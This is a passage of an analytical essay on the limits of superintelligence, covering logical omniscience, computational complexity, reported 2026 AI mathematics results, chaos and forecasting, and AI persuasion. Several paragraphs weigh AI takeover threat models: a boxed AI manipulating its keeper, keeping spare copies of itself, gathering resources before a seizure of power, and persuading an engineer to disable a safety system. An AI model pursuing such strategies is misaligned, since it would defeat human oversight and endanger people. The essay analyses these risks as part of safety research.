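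A machine would not have to predict everything, though. It would need only one plan that works, and could restrict itself to materials and reactions that it can calculate reliably, as an engineer designs a new bridge with standard steel beams. It could also build experiments into the plan and prepare for each possible result, so that work would not have to stop while it thought. This is the best argument for expecting a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do. Its weakness is that engineers can rely on standard beams only because people have spent more than a century testing steel and watching structures fail.

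Nuclear weapons are a good test of how far simulation can go. The United States has not exploded one since 1992, and checks its stockpile with supercomputers and smaller experiments. But its scientists can compare their programs with records of more than 1,000 earlier explosions. The designer of a completely new kind of machine, such as the ones humanity builds in Yudkowsky's story, would have no such records.

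## How far can reasoning go once the facts are given?

A mathematician, unlike the designer of a new machine, has all the facts at the start. The axioms and definitions determine the answer, so there is nothing to measure. Mathematics is therefore the best place to see how far inference can go by itself.

### Knowing everything that follows

The unlimited reading of inference has a formal version called *logical omniscience*. An agent is logically omniscient if it knows every consequence of what it knows:

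if the agent knows φ, and ψ follows from φ, then the agent knows ψ.

The problem goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which founded the modern logic of knowledge. In this approach, to know something is to be able to rule out every possible world in which it is false. If ψ follows from φ, then φ is false in every world where ψ is false. An agent that knows φ has therefore ruled out all of those worlds, and so knows ψ without doing any reasoning. Hintikka did not think people know everything that follows from what they know. He took his rules to describe what argument could bring a person to accept, which may be far more than they have worked out.

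No finite reasoner can be logically omniscient, as the digits of π show. The definition of π determines every digit, so a logically omniscient agent that understood the definition would know them all, but no finite memory can hold infinitely many digits. A machine could instead calculate digits on request. But if its running time is limited, some digits are so far along that it could not finish reading the number that gives their position.

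### Guessing before the proof

Standard probability theory makes the same impossible demand, because it requires certainty about any claim that logic can prove or disprove. A perfect Bayesian must therefore assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to the claim that the trillion-trillionth digit of π is a 7, while a sensible person who can't calculate the digit would say 10%.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a reasoner that can be unsure in this way. It works like a betting market.

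1. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the sentence.
2. A slow but reliable theorem prover settles more sentences every day.
3. The traders are all the computer programs that run reasonably fast. They buy and sell on the basis of past prices.
4. The reasoner must set prices so that no trader can win without limit while risking only a limited sum.

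Suppose the market charges 30 cents for each share in a sentence of the form "digit number *n* of π is a 7". A trader who sells 1,000 of these shares collects $300 and pays out about $100, since roughly one digit in ten is a 7. That trader could keep winning forever, so the fourth condition forces the price down towards 10 cents. If a program can find a pattern that predicts which sentences turn out to be true, the same condition makes the prices follow that pattern, often long before the theorem prover reaches those sentences.

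Unlike AIXI, such a market could run on a computer, but it would be far too slow to be practical. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. The theory is valuable because it shows that a mind can fall far short of logical omniscience and still hold reasonable beliefs about what it has not yet worked out. Most mathematicians, for example, have believed the Riemann hypothesis for decades on evidence that falls short of proof.

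### Questions that no procedure settles

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms, and the set is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from it. The axioms also can't be used to prove their own consistency. A superintelligence could add an undecided statement as a new axiom, but it would need some reason other than proof for thinking the statement true, and the larger set would still leave other statements undecided.

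The halting problem, which defeats AIXI, puts a similar limit on predicting programs. Turing's argument is short.

1. Suppose a program H can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop.
2. Write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.
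3. Run D on its own text. D stops if H answers that it will not, and runs forever if H answers that it will stop.
4. H is wrong about D either way, so no such program exists.

No method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but a clever reasoner can still settle many individual cases. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians finished working out which of the simplest computers with five internal states ever stop. The longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. But mathematicians have also built a machine with fewer than 800 states whose behavior the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but they cannot prove that it does.

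Yampolskiy is right that a machine could be superintelligent without settling such questions. They would matter more to a system trying to predict what a successor it had designed would do. No method can predict this for every possible design, so the system would have to restrict itself to designs it could analyse.

### Questions that take too long

Other questions have answers that a machine could find, but only after an enormous amount of work. *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n* (1981), by Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein, proves this for a version of chess played on boards of any size, with more pieces on larger boards and no rule that ends long games in a draw. Any method for deciding who wins from a given position needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board. The proof does not depend on any unproved assumption,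 so no future algorithm can avoid this growth.

A computer that runs a billion billion (10¹⁸) steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, completes about 3.15 × 10²⁵ steps in a year. The table uses this computer to show how fast exponential growth is, comparing a problem of size *n* that takes *n*³ steps with one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Steps needed | Largest *n* in one year | Largest *n* on a computer a million times faster |
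|---|---|---|
| *n*³ | 316 million | 31.6 billion |
| 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 84 | 104 |

A millionfold gain in speed makes the largest manageable problem a hundred times larger if the number of steps grows as *n*<sup>3</sup>, but adds only about 20 to its size if the number grows as 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Yampolskiy suggests that other kinds of computer, such as quantum computers, would avoid most limits of this sort. The known quantum method for searching through 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities takes about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps, so if an ordinary computer could manage a the search up to *n* = 84, a quantum computer running at the same speed could manage it only up to about *n* = 168.

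### A supposed limit that fell in 2026

Many of the limits computer scientists cite are conjectures. The most famous is that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of their size, such as *n*³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. If the two were equal, finding a solution would never be vastly harder than checking one, and a machine with a practical algorithm for NP problems could prove any theorem that has a reasonably short proof.

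The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. In an everyday version, a host with *n* possible guests must find a guest list that meets every condition in a set. Each condition can be met in any of three ways, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carla stays away". Checking a guest list is easy, but there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible lists. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least about 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps on the hardest cases.

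The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found faster algorithms, and both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Anthropic's model found its algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). For OpenAI's algorithm, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives a number of steps that grows roughly as

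2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>,

where the *O* hides a constant. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* eventually falls below any *c*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it falls extremely slowly. If *n* were the number of atoms in the observable universe, the fraction would still be about one half.

In practice, nothing has changed yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of Anthropic's type bring no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Both figures far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 2²⁶⁶.

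Whether P equals NP remains open, because the new algorithms' running times still grow far faster than any fixed power of *n*. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old draft on why people think the two classes differ. One reason is that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed, though the draft acknowledges that this is not mathematical evidence. This reason looks even weaker now that a similar record of failure has proved misleading about the exponential time hypothesis. The draft's better reason is that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP, which seems too good to be true.

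The refutation also weakens Yampolskiy's earlier view that, on problems too hard to solve exactly, improvements will come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. An AI refuted the hypothesis by finding a better algorithm. A proved limit, like the one for chess, applies even to a superintelligence, but a conjectured limit may only reflect that people have not yet thought of a better method.

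### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Even a proved limit may matter little in practice, because it usually concerns the hardest cases. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve problems like 3-SAT with millions of variables, since real designs have structure that a program can exploit. A program can beat every human player at chess on an ordinary board despite the limit for *n* × *n* chess. For draughts (checkers), as Yampolskiy notes, researchers have worked out perfect play, so greater intelligence could not improve on it.

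Good approximations are often enough. Nobody has proved which route through the world's 1.9 million towns is shortest, but mathematicians have found one that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

Some problems are hard even to approximate, and AI has helped to establish this. Suppose a city wants to post as few guards as possible at junctions so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. A simple method is to pick any unguarded street, post guards at both ends, and repeat. This never uses more than twice the minimum, because every solution needs at least one guard from each pair. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a proof of the unique games conjecture among a large batch of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI also formalised the proof in Lean. The proof implies that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably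 better result than twice the minimum.

But this too applies to the worst possible street plans. Real streets mostly lie flat, with few bridges and tunnels, and fast methods for flat maps can get as close to the minimum as anyone likes.

A problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in the cases that ordinarily arise, but a superintelligence could rely on this least where an opponent chooses the problem. A cryptographer picks keys at random from a set that seems to contain almost no easy ones, so a machine trying to break the code can't count on getting an easy key, although nobody has proved that the standard codes are hard to break. For most other purposes, a superintelligence would need only good solutions to the problems it actually meets, and the theory of worst-case difficulty does little to rule that out.

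### Four open problems

Besides the exponential time hypothesis, AI settled three famous older problems in 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing have 12 such pairs, and Erdős showed that larger grids, suitably scaled, have somewhat more than a fixed multiple of *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement has many more pairs than the grid. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that some arrangements have far more. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

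The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about formulas built from powers and products of several variables. For example, the formula that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*) can be undone by another of the same kind, which turns (*u*, *v*) into (*u* − *v*², *v*). The Jacobian determinant measures how a formula stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a formula of the same kind will undo the original.

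By July a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. Adding variables that stay unchanged extends it to any larger number of variables. Anyone can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

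The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is equivalent to the claim that a standard formula estimates the number of primes below *x* with an error no larger than roughly √*x* log *x*. For *x* = 10²⁰, it guarantees that the estimate is within about 18 billion of the true count, which is over two billion billion. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with Claude. By his account, he steered the work towards a combination of ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and Claude then went far beyond what he could have done himself.

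Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks.

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
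4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can never accept a false one.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

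People contributed very different amounts to these results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine comparison in which Alpöge provided months of expert guidance, while most of the results in OpenAI's October batch came from single prompts. That batch settled 372 major open problems, but Computational Complexity points out that this was under 10% of those OpenAI's system attempted.

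### Solving and understanding

On 11 September, before the last two of these results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solutions are only a proxy for understanding, the real goal, and that the race for them harms mathematics.

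The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good example of reasoning that people struggle to follow. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary language runs to 60,000 pages. Alpöge first gave the figure as more than 250,000, which he later admitted was a joke. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers leaves thirteen essential steps as unproved hypotheses. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that still lacks one of the necessary estimates.

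Understanding a proof may simply take longer than producing it. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis became readable even faster. Human experts produced simplified proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a still simpler one from a month later.

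The medallists' objection is mainly about what mathematics is for, and they do not dispute that the machines' deductions are valid. But mathematicians use their understanding of a proof to decide what to ask next, and the four results answered questions that people had already asked. The results are therefore better evidence that a machine can solve a given problem than that it can choose a fruitful direction for research by itself.

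### Long chains and proof checkers

Even rare errors can ruin a long argument. If each step is 99% likely to be right, a 100-step argument has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no error. By Rubinstein's count, the Riemann proof depends on 1,484,729 separate definitions and theorems in Lean. A reasoner working without checks could make at most about one error per two million of these and still have a 50% chance of getting them all right.

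A proof checker changes the arithmetic because it rejects a bad step before anything rests on it. The model can then try again. At 99% accuracy, 100 correct steps take about 101 attempts. Even a model that got only one attempt in 100 right would finish after about 10,000 attempts, and the finished proof would be as sound as one by a perfect reasoner. A checker therefore lets developers turn computing power into reliability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year, and at that rate 10,000 attempts would cost less after seven years than one does today. (The checker guarantees only that each step is valid, and the model still has to find steps that lead somewhere.)

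*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that people must still check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained the statement. For the exponential time hypothesis, Szeider found that OpenAI's formal statement was correct but gave a slightly weaker bound than the paper.

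In law, people usually disagree about the statement itself. A program can confirm that a cited case exists and is quoted accurately, but not that a precedent is close enough to apply or that a delay was "reasonable". The Third Circuit and its critics at Authors Alliance drew opposite conclusions about copyright's merger doctrine from the same Westlaw headnotes, and neither side made an error a program could have caught. A strategist's plan depends on how an opponent will respond. In politics, people also disagree about which outcome would be best, so even a perfect forecast would not settle the argument.

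A system without a checker can run several copies of a model and accept the majority's answer. If three copies are each right 99% of the time at each step, the majority is right 99.97% of the time, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds 97% of the time instead of 37%. But this works only if the copies err independently, so voting corrects random mistakes much better than mistakes the copies share.

The main disagreement is over how far skill will spread from fields with reliable checks to fields without them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. That would be enough for Good's intelligence explosion but not for Bostrom's takeover, which also needs strategy and persuasion. MAI-DxO's diagnoses suggest that some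 skill extends beyond formal proof, but medicine, unlike much of politics, has right answers that doctors can eventually confirm.

### Where deduction is already superhuman

The table gives the strongest reading of superhuman inference that the evidence supports in each field.

| Field | How people check an answer | Reading met |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts, and chess with seven pieces or fewer | Complete calculation | Strong |
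| Full chess and Go | Results of games | Weak |
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science, for precisely stated problems | Proof checkers and experts | Weak |
| Law, strategy and politics | Courts, opponents and voters, slowly and with much dispute | None established |

In mathematics, the weak reading doesn't mean that AI can solve every problem a person can, and models still fail some easy questions. But AI has settled hundreds of major open problems at once, which no person has ever done, and it refuted the exponential time hypothesis without human help. The Riemann hypothesis result is less clear evidence, because Alpöge's guidance may have been essential.

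Nothing suggests that machines are close to the best possible mathematical reasoning. If a proof of 17 million lines can shrink to 76,000 in five days, the first version was far from optimal, and nobody knows how short the proof could get. Gödel's and Turing's theorems rule out unlimited inference in every field that includes arithmetic.

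## How far ahead can any mind predict and control events?

A proof checker can confirm a theorem as soon as it is written, but whether a plan works depends on future events. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could do the necessary calculations. For this intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson quote him because his picture gives a natural reason to expect great things of a superintelligence. If the world is that predictable, a clever enough mind should be able to exploit it.

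Laplace gave his intellect perfect data, which nobody can have, because every instrument has limited precision. Often this hardly matters. If a controller misjudges a train's position by a metre, the forecast of where it will be in an hour is also off by about a metre. In a chaotic system, however, small errors grow exponentially:

error at time *t* = starting error × e<sup>*λt*</sup>,

where *λ* measures how fast the system amplifies errors. Rearranging the formula gives the time for which a forecast stays useful:

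horizon = (1/*λ*) × ln(largest acceptable error / starting error).

The length of a forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount of time.

### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts illustrates this with a simplified game of pinball. The table is flat and frictionless, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between three round disks for as long as possible. Two balls that start a tiny distance *db* apart and move in the same direction show how errors grow.

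1. The first ball hits a disk of radius *R* slightly off centre, at a point where the surface is at an angle *θ* to its path. The second hits where the angle differs by *dθ* = *db* / (*R* cos *θ*).
2. A bounce doubles this difference, so the two paths now diverge by an angle of 2*dθ*.
3. The next disk is at least a distance *L* away. By the time the balls reach it, they are at least 2*L* *dθ* apart, which is at least (2*L*/*R*) × *db*.

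With disks of radius 2 cm that are 5 cm apart, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. At a factor of five, an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 0.04 mm after eight bounces and 2.4 cm after twelve. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk could miss it completely. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, since 5⁴ is 625.

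AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces of a pinball, because quantum mechanics rules out locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That limit is too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ m, which is enough to predict about 22 bounces. The correction makes little difference to the argument, because ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces. In practice, vibrations and imperfections in the table would probably spoil the forecast much sooner.

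### One more day of warning

Weather is the best-known chaotic system that people depend on. Heninger and Johnson say that detailed simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than the average weather for the place and season. Forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate for decades while computers have become exponentially more powerful, as we would expect if forecasts improve with the logarithm of computing power.

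The formula may even overstate how far ahead forecasters can predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so a mistake about one thundercloud doubles much sooner than a mistake about a whole storm system. If so, each improvement in measurement adds less time to the forecast than the one before. He estimated that even near-perfect measurements could not extend detailed forecasts much beyond two weeks.

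Forecasts can still improve within that limit. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day hurricane forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day is very valuable to a city that has to evacuate, but it does not suggest that anyone will soon be able to predict a month ahead which street a hurricane will hit.

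A forecaster can often predict averages much further ahead than details. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a given day next March, but an insurer can estimate how many wet days to expect. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could find statistical patterns that people have missed. They add that in some chaotic systems the averages also shift unpredictably, so this kind of forecast fails too.

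### Control without prediction

An agent can achieve a goal without predicting everything. People can't forecast next winter's storms, but they can build sound roofs and store food. They have always lived with chaos, and it did not stop them from reaching the Moon. Anyone who expects chaos to stop a superintelligence has to show that people already exploit nearly all the regularity in the world, which would also mean that human technology can improve little further.

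Skilled pinball players avoid the problem by limiting the time the ball spends in the chaotic part of the table. According to AI Impacts, they catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers.

A machine could also correct errors as they arise. Suppose it has a magnet that can nudge the ball and a camera that locates the ball to within 0.01 mm, which is 100,000 times less precise than the measurement accurate to the size of an atom that allowed 12 bounces. From a single picture, the machine can predict fewer than five bounces. If it takes a new picture after every bounce, the error reaches only about 0.05 mm before the magnet corrects it, and the machine can keep the ball between the disks indefinitely.

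Chaos can reduce the effort needed to control a system, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the early 1980s NASA used very little fuel to redirect an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet. It combined small engine burns with repeated passes by the Moon, whose gravity magnified the effect of the burns.

This kind of control works only while the controller can keep observing the system and act on it strongly enough before the errors grow too large. Nobody has a way to act on a hurricane that strongly. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that people can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would take new adjustments every day.

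The same page dismisses a familiar kind of story, in which an isolated AI makes a single remark to its keeper. The remark changes the keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories building deadly nanomachines. No intelligence could plan this, because the chain passes through too many chaotic systems and the AI can't correct it along the way. An AI with an internet connection would not need such foresight, because it could send a message, read the reply and adjust its plan, as a human would. Cutting off a system's access to the outside world therefore removes its ability to correct its plans as well as a source of information.

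Opponents make control harder because they also observe events and act to counter changes they don't want. If a machine nudges a share price upwards, traders who think the price is wrong will push it back down. An opponent can also be unpredictable on purpose. Someone who chooses between rock, paper and scissors by rolling a die breaks even on average against any player, including a superintelligence.

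A planner can prepare for several outcomes instead of predicting one, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. A plan with ten stages and three possible results at each can unfold in 59,049 ways. The planner needs actions that work in many of these, such as building up money or keeping a spare copy of itself. A plan that has to stay secret and succeed at the first attempt allows the fewest such precautions.

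### How predictable is politics?

Microscopic events can also change the course of history. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) recounts a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who imagine that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been conceived as a girl. The twentieth century would have gone differently, but nobody can work out how.

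No known equation gives *λ* for elections or wars, so researchers have to test forecasters to find out how predictable these events are. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. They think most of the remaining error is "irreducible" because the events themselves are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

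The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, makes the disagreement precise. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives probability *p* to an event whose real chance is *q*, the average score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

A better forecaster can reduce the first part to zero, but the second part is irreducible error. For an event with a 90% chance, a forecast of 80% scores 0.10 on average, and a perfect forecast still scores 0.09. But nobody can observe *q*, and its value depends on what a forecaster could in principle find out. For Laplace's intellect, every *q* would be 0 or 1, and no irreducible error would remain.

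People have misjudged how far ahead events can be predicted before. In the political scientist Philip Tetlock's early research, experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of people who simply read newspapers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible. Tetlock's later tournaments identified "superforecasters", volunteers who did consistently well and beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. They forecast events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants forecast events 100 days ahead, according to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* This shows that ordinary performance was well short of the limit for questions about the coming year, though it doesn't refute Kahneman and Klein, who were writing about much longer periods.

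The same paper suggests that a machine might gain more by keeping track of far more causes and steps than people can, and by checking each part of its model against what happened. According to Klein, people's mental simulations rarely involve more than about three causes and six steps. An expert who forecast Poland's move to a market economy fairly well used just three factors: inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. A machine would still miss some events, but a forecaster who did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 could have made good predictions afterwards about whether the United States would threaten the Taliban with war.

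### Machines against superforecasters

AI forecasters caught up with people quickly. They are usually language models inside a larger program that searches for news, splits a question into parts and combines several estimates. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores since 2024. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people did better.

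| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest result is close to a draw, but luck has a large effect on these scores, so the teams may not be equally good. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a margin of error of almost nine points either way for the spring of 2025. If the margin was similar in the summer of 2026, either team could be several points better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

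ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. Its questions come partly from data series, such as share prices, and partly from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than superforecasters' 0.081, and the institute projected that AI would draw level in late 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published slightly ahead of that projection in July 2026, found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

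The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them to later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest, but the institute acknowledges the problem with the baseline and planned a new round with people for the autumn of 2026.

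A second objection is that forecasters receive the current market price on the market questions, so someone who copied it would do well without any skill. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared all 527 forecasters on the leaderboard with the prices they had received and found that none had reliably beaten the price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The tie between people and machines on these questions may therefore partly reflect the price that both were given.

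Live contests avoid both problems. In the Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. By 20 August a bot called Laertes was leading the summer cup, and Robert de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but he has changed his mind.

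Bots are also cheap and fast. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a bot whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, it gave a 7% chance. Another bot gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems had entered the market. Markets are hard to predict partly because a pattern tends to disappear once people trade on it.

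Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not outperform trained people at forecasting still stands, because bots have only matched them so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be so. It is plausible that the forecasting prediction will soon be false, but premature to say that it already is. If people are near the limit of how well events can be forecast, the bots should level off at about their current performance. Alexander expects it to be clear within two years whether they do.

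### How much room is left?

Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, starts with the case that even good forecasts can't be much more accurate than simple ones. A 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on films' box-office takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep results uncertain, for example by capping salaries so teams are evenly matched. On mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters beat blind guessing by about three times the margin that the markets did on sport.

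He then estimates how good forecasting could get. In one estimate, he assumes that the step from the best people to the best possible AI is as large as the step from ordinary superforecasters to the best human team. In another, he uses the gap between human chess champions and the best chess programs. By his estimates, if a market gives a 50% chance to an event that goes on to happen, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. He describes the arithmetic as very approximate, and puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70%.

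A small advantage like this helps a great deal when it can be used repeatedly. A trader with a 54% chance of winning each of a thousand independent bets at even odds has a better than 99% chance of finishing ahead. The advantage would help a machine much less in a single attempt to seize power. If the outcome were that uncertain, the attempt would still have close to even odds of success. The machine would gain more by improving its odds, through acquiring resources or waiting, than by predicting the result more accurately.

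AI Impacts discusses a related argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for goals in the distant future. They point to Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts that this reduced role for intelligence would let people with simpler AI tools compete with a superintelligence. Leaders may owe their positions partly to charisma, and finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic situation is a hard intellectual task. Intelligence may still help in such situations, but by a smaller amount.

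### Persuading people

Chaos might also protect people from manipulation. A machine could in theory simulate someone's brain, try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked best. AI Impacts argues that this would fail, because some networks of neurons are chaotic and amplify errors in less than a second. Even the most accurate copy that physics allows would soon behave differently from the original in whatever the chaotic parts control.

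Deceiving a person does not require simulating their brain. Confidence tricksters rely on common human weaknesses, watch how their victims react and change their approach. They can also choose their victims. If a fraudulent message works on one person in ten thousand, sending it to ten million people will produce about a thousand victims, even though the sender could not have named them in advance.

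Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They stress "against their own interests" because many experiments ignore that condition. In one set of tests of Google DeepMind's models, for example, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

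*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants earned money for correct quiz answers while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The partner was either Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to succeed. Participants followed Claude nearly eight percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders. When Claude argued for wrong answers, participants got more questions wrong and earned less.

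This counts against the prediction, though not decisively. The participants lost small sums, they did not know that they were acting against their interests, and the human persuaders were not professionals. Persuading an engineer to disable a safety system is a very different task. Researchers cannot ethically test that, so the evidence about high stakes will probably come from real frauds.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive, so developers had evidently not reached the limit of how persuasive a model can be. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, which tended to be less accurate. A machine could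 also have considerable influence without being unusually persuasive, because its copies could talk to millions of people at once and never lose patience.

### A proof that superhuman AI cannot exist

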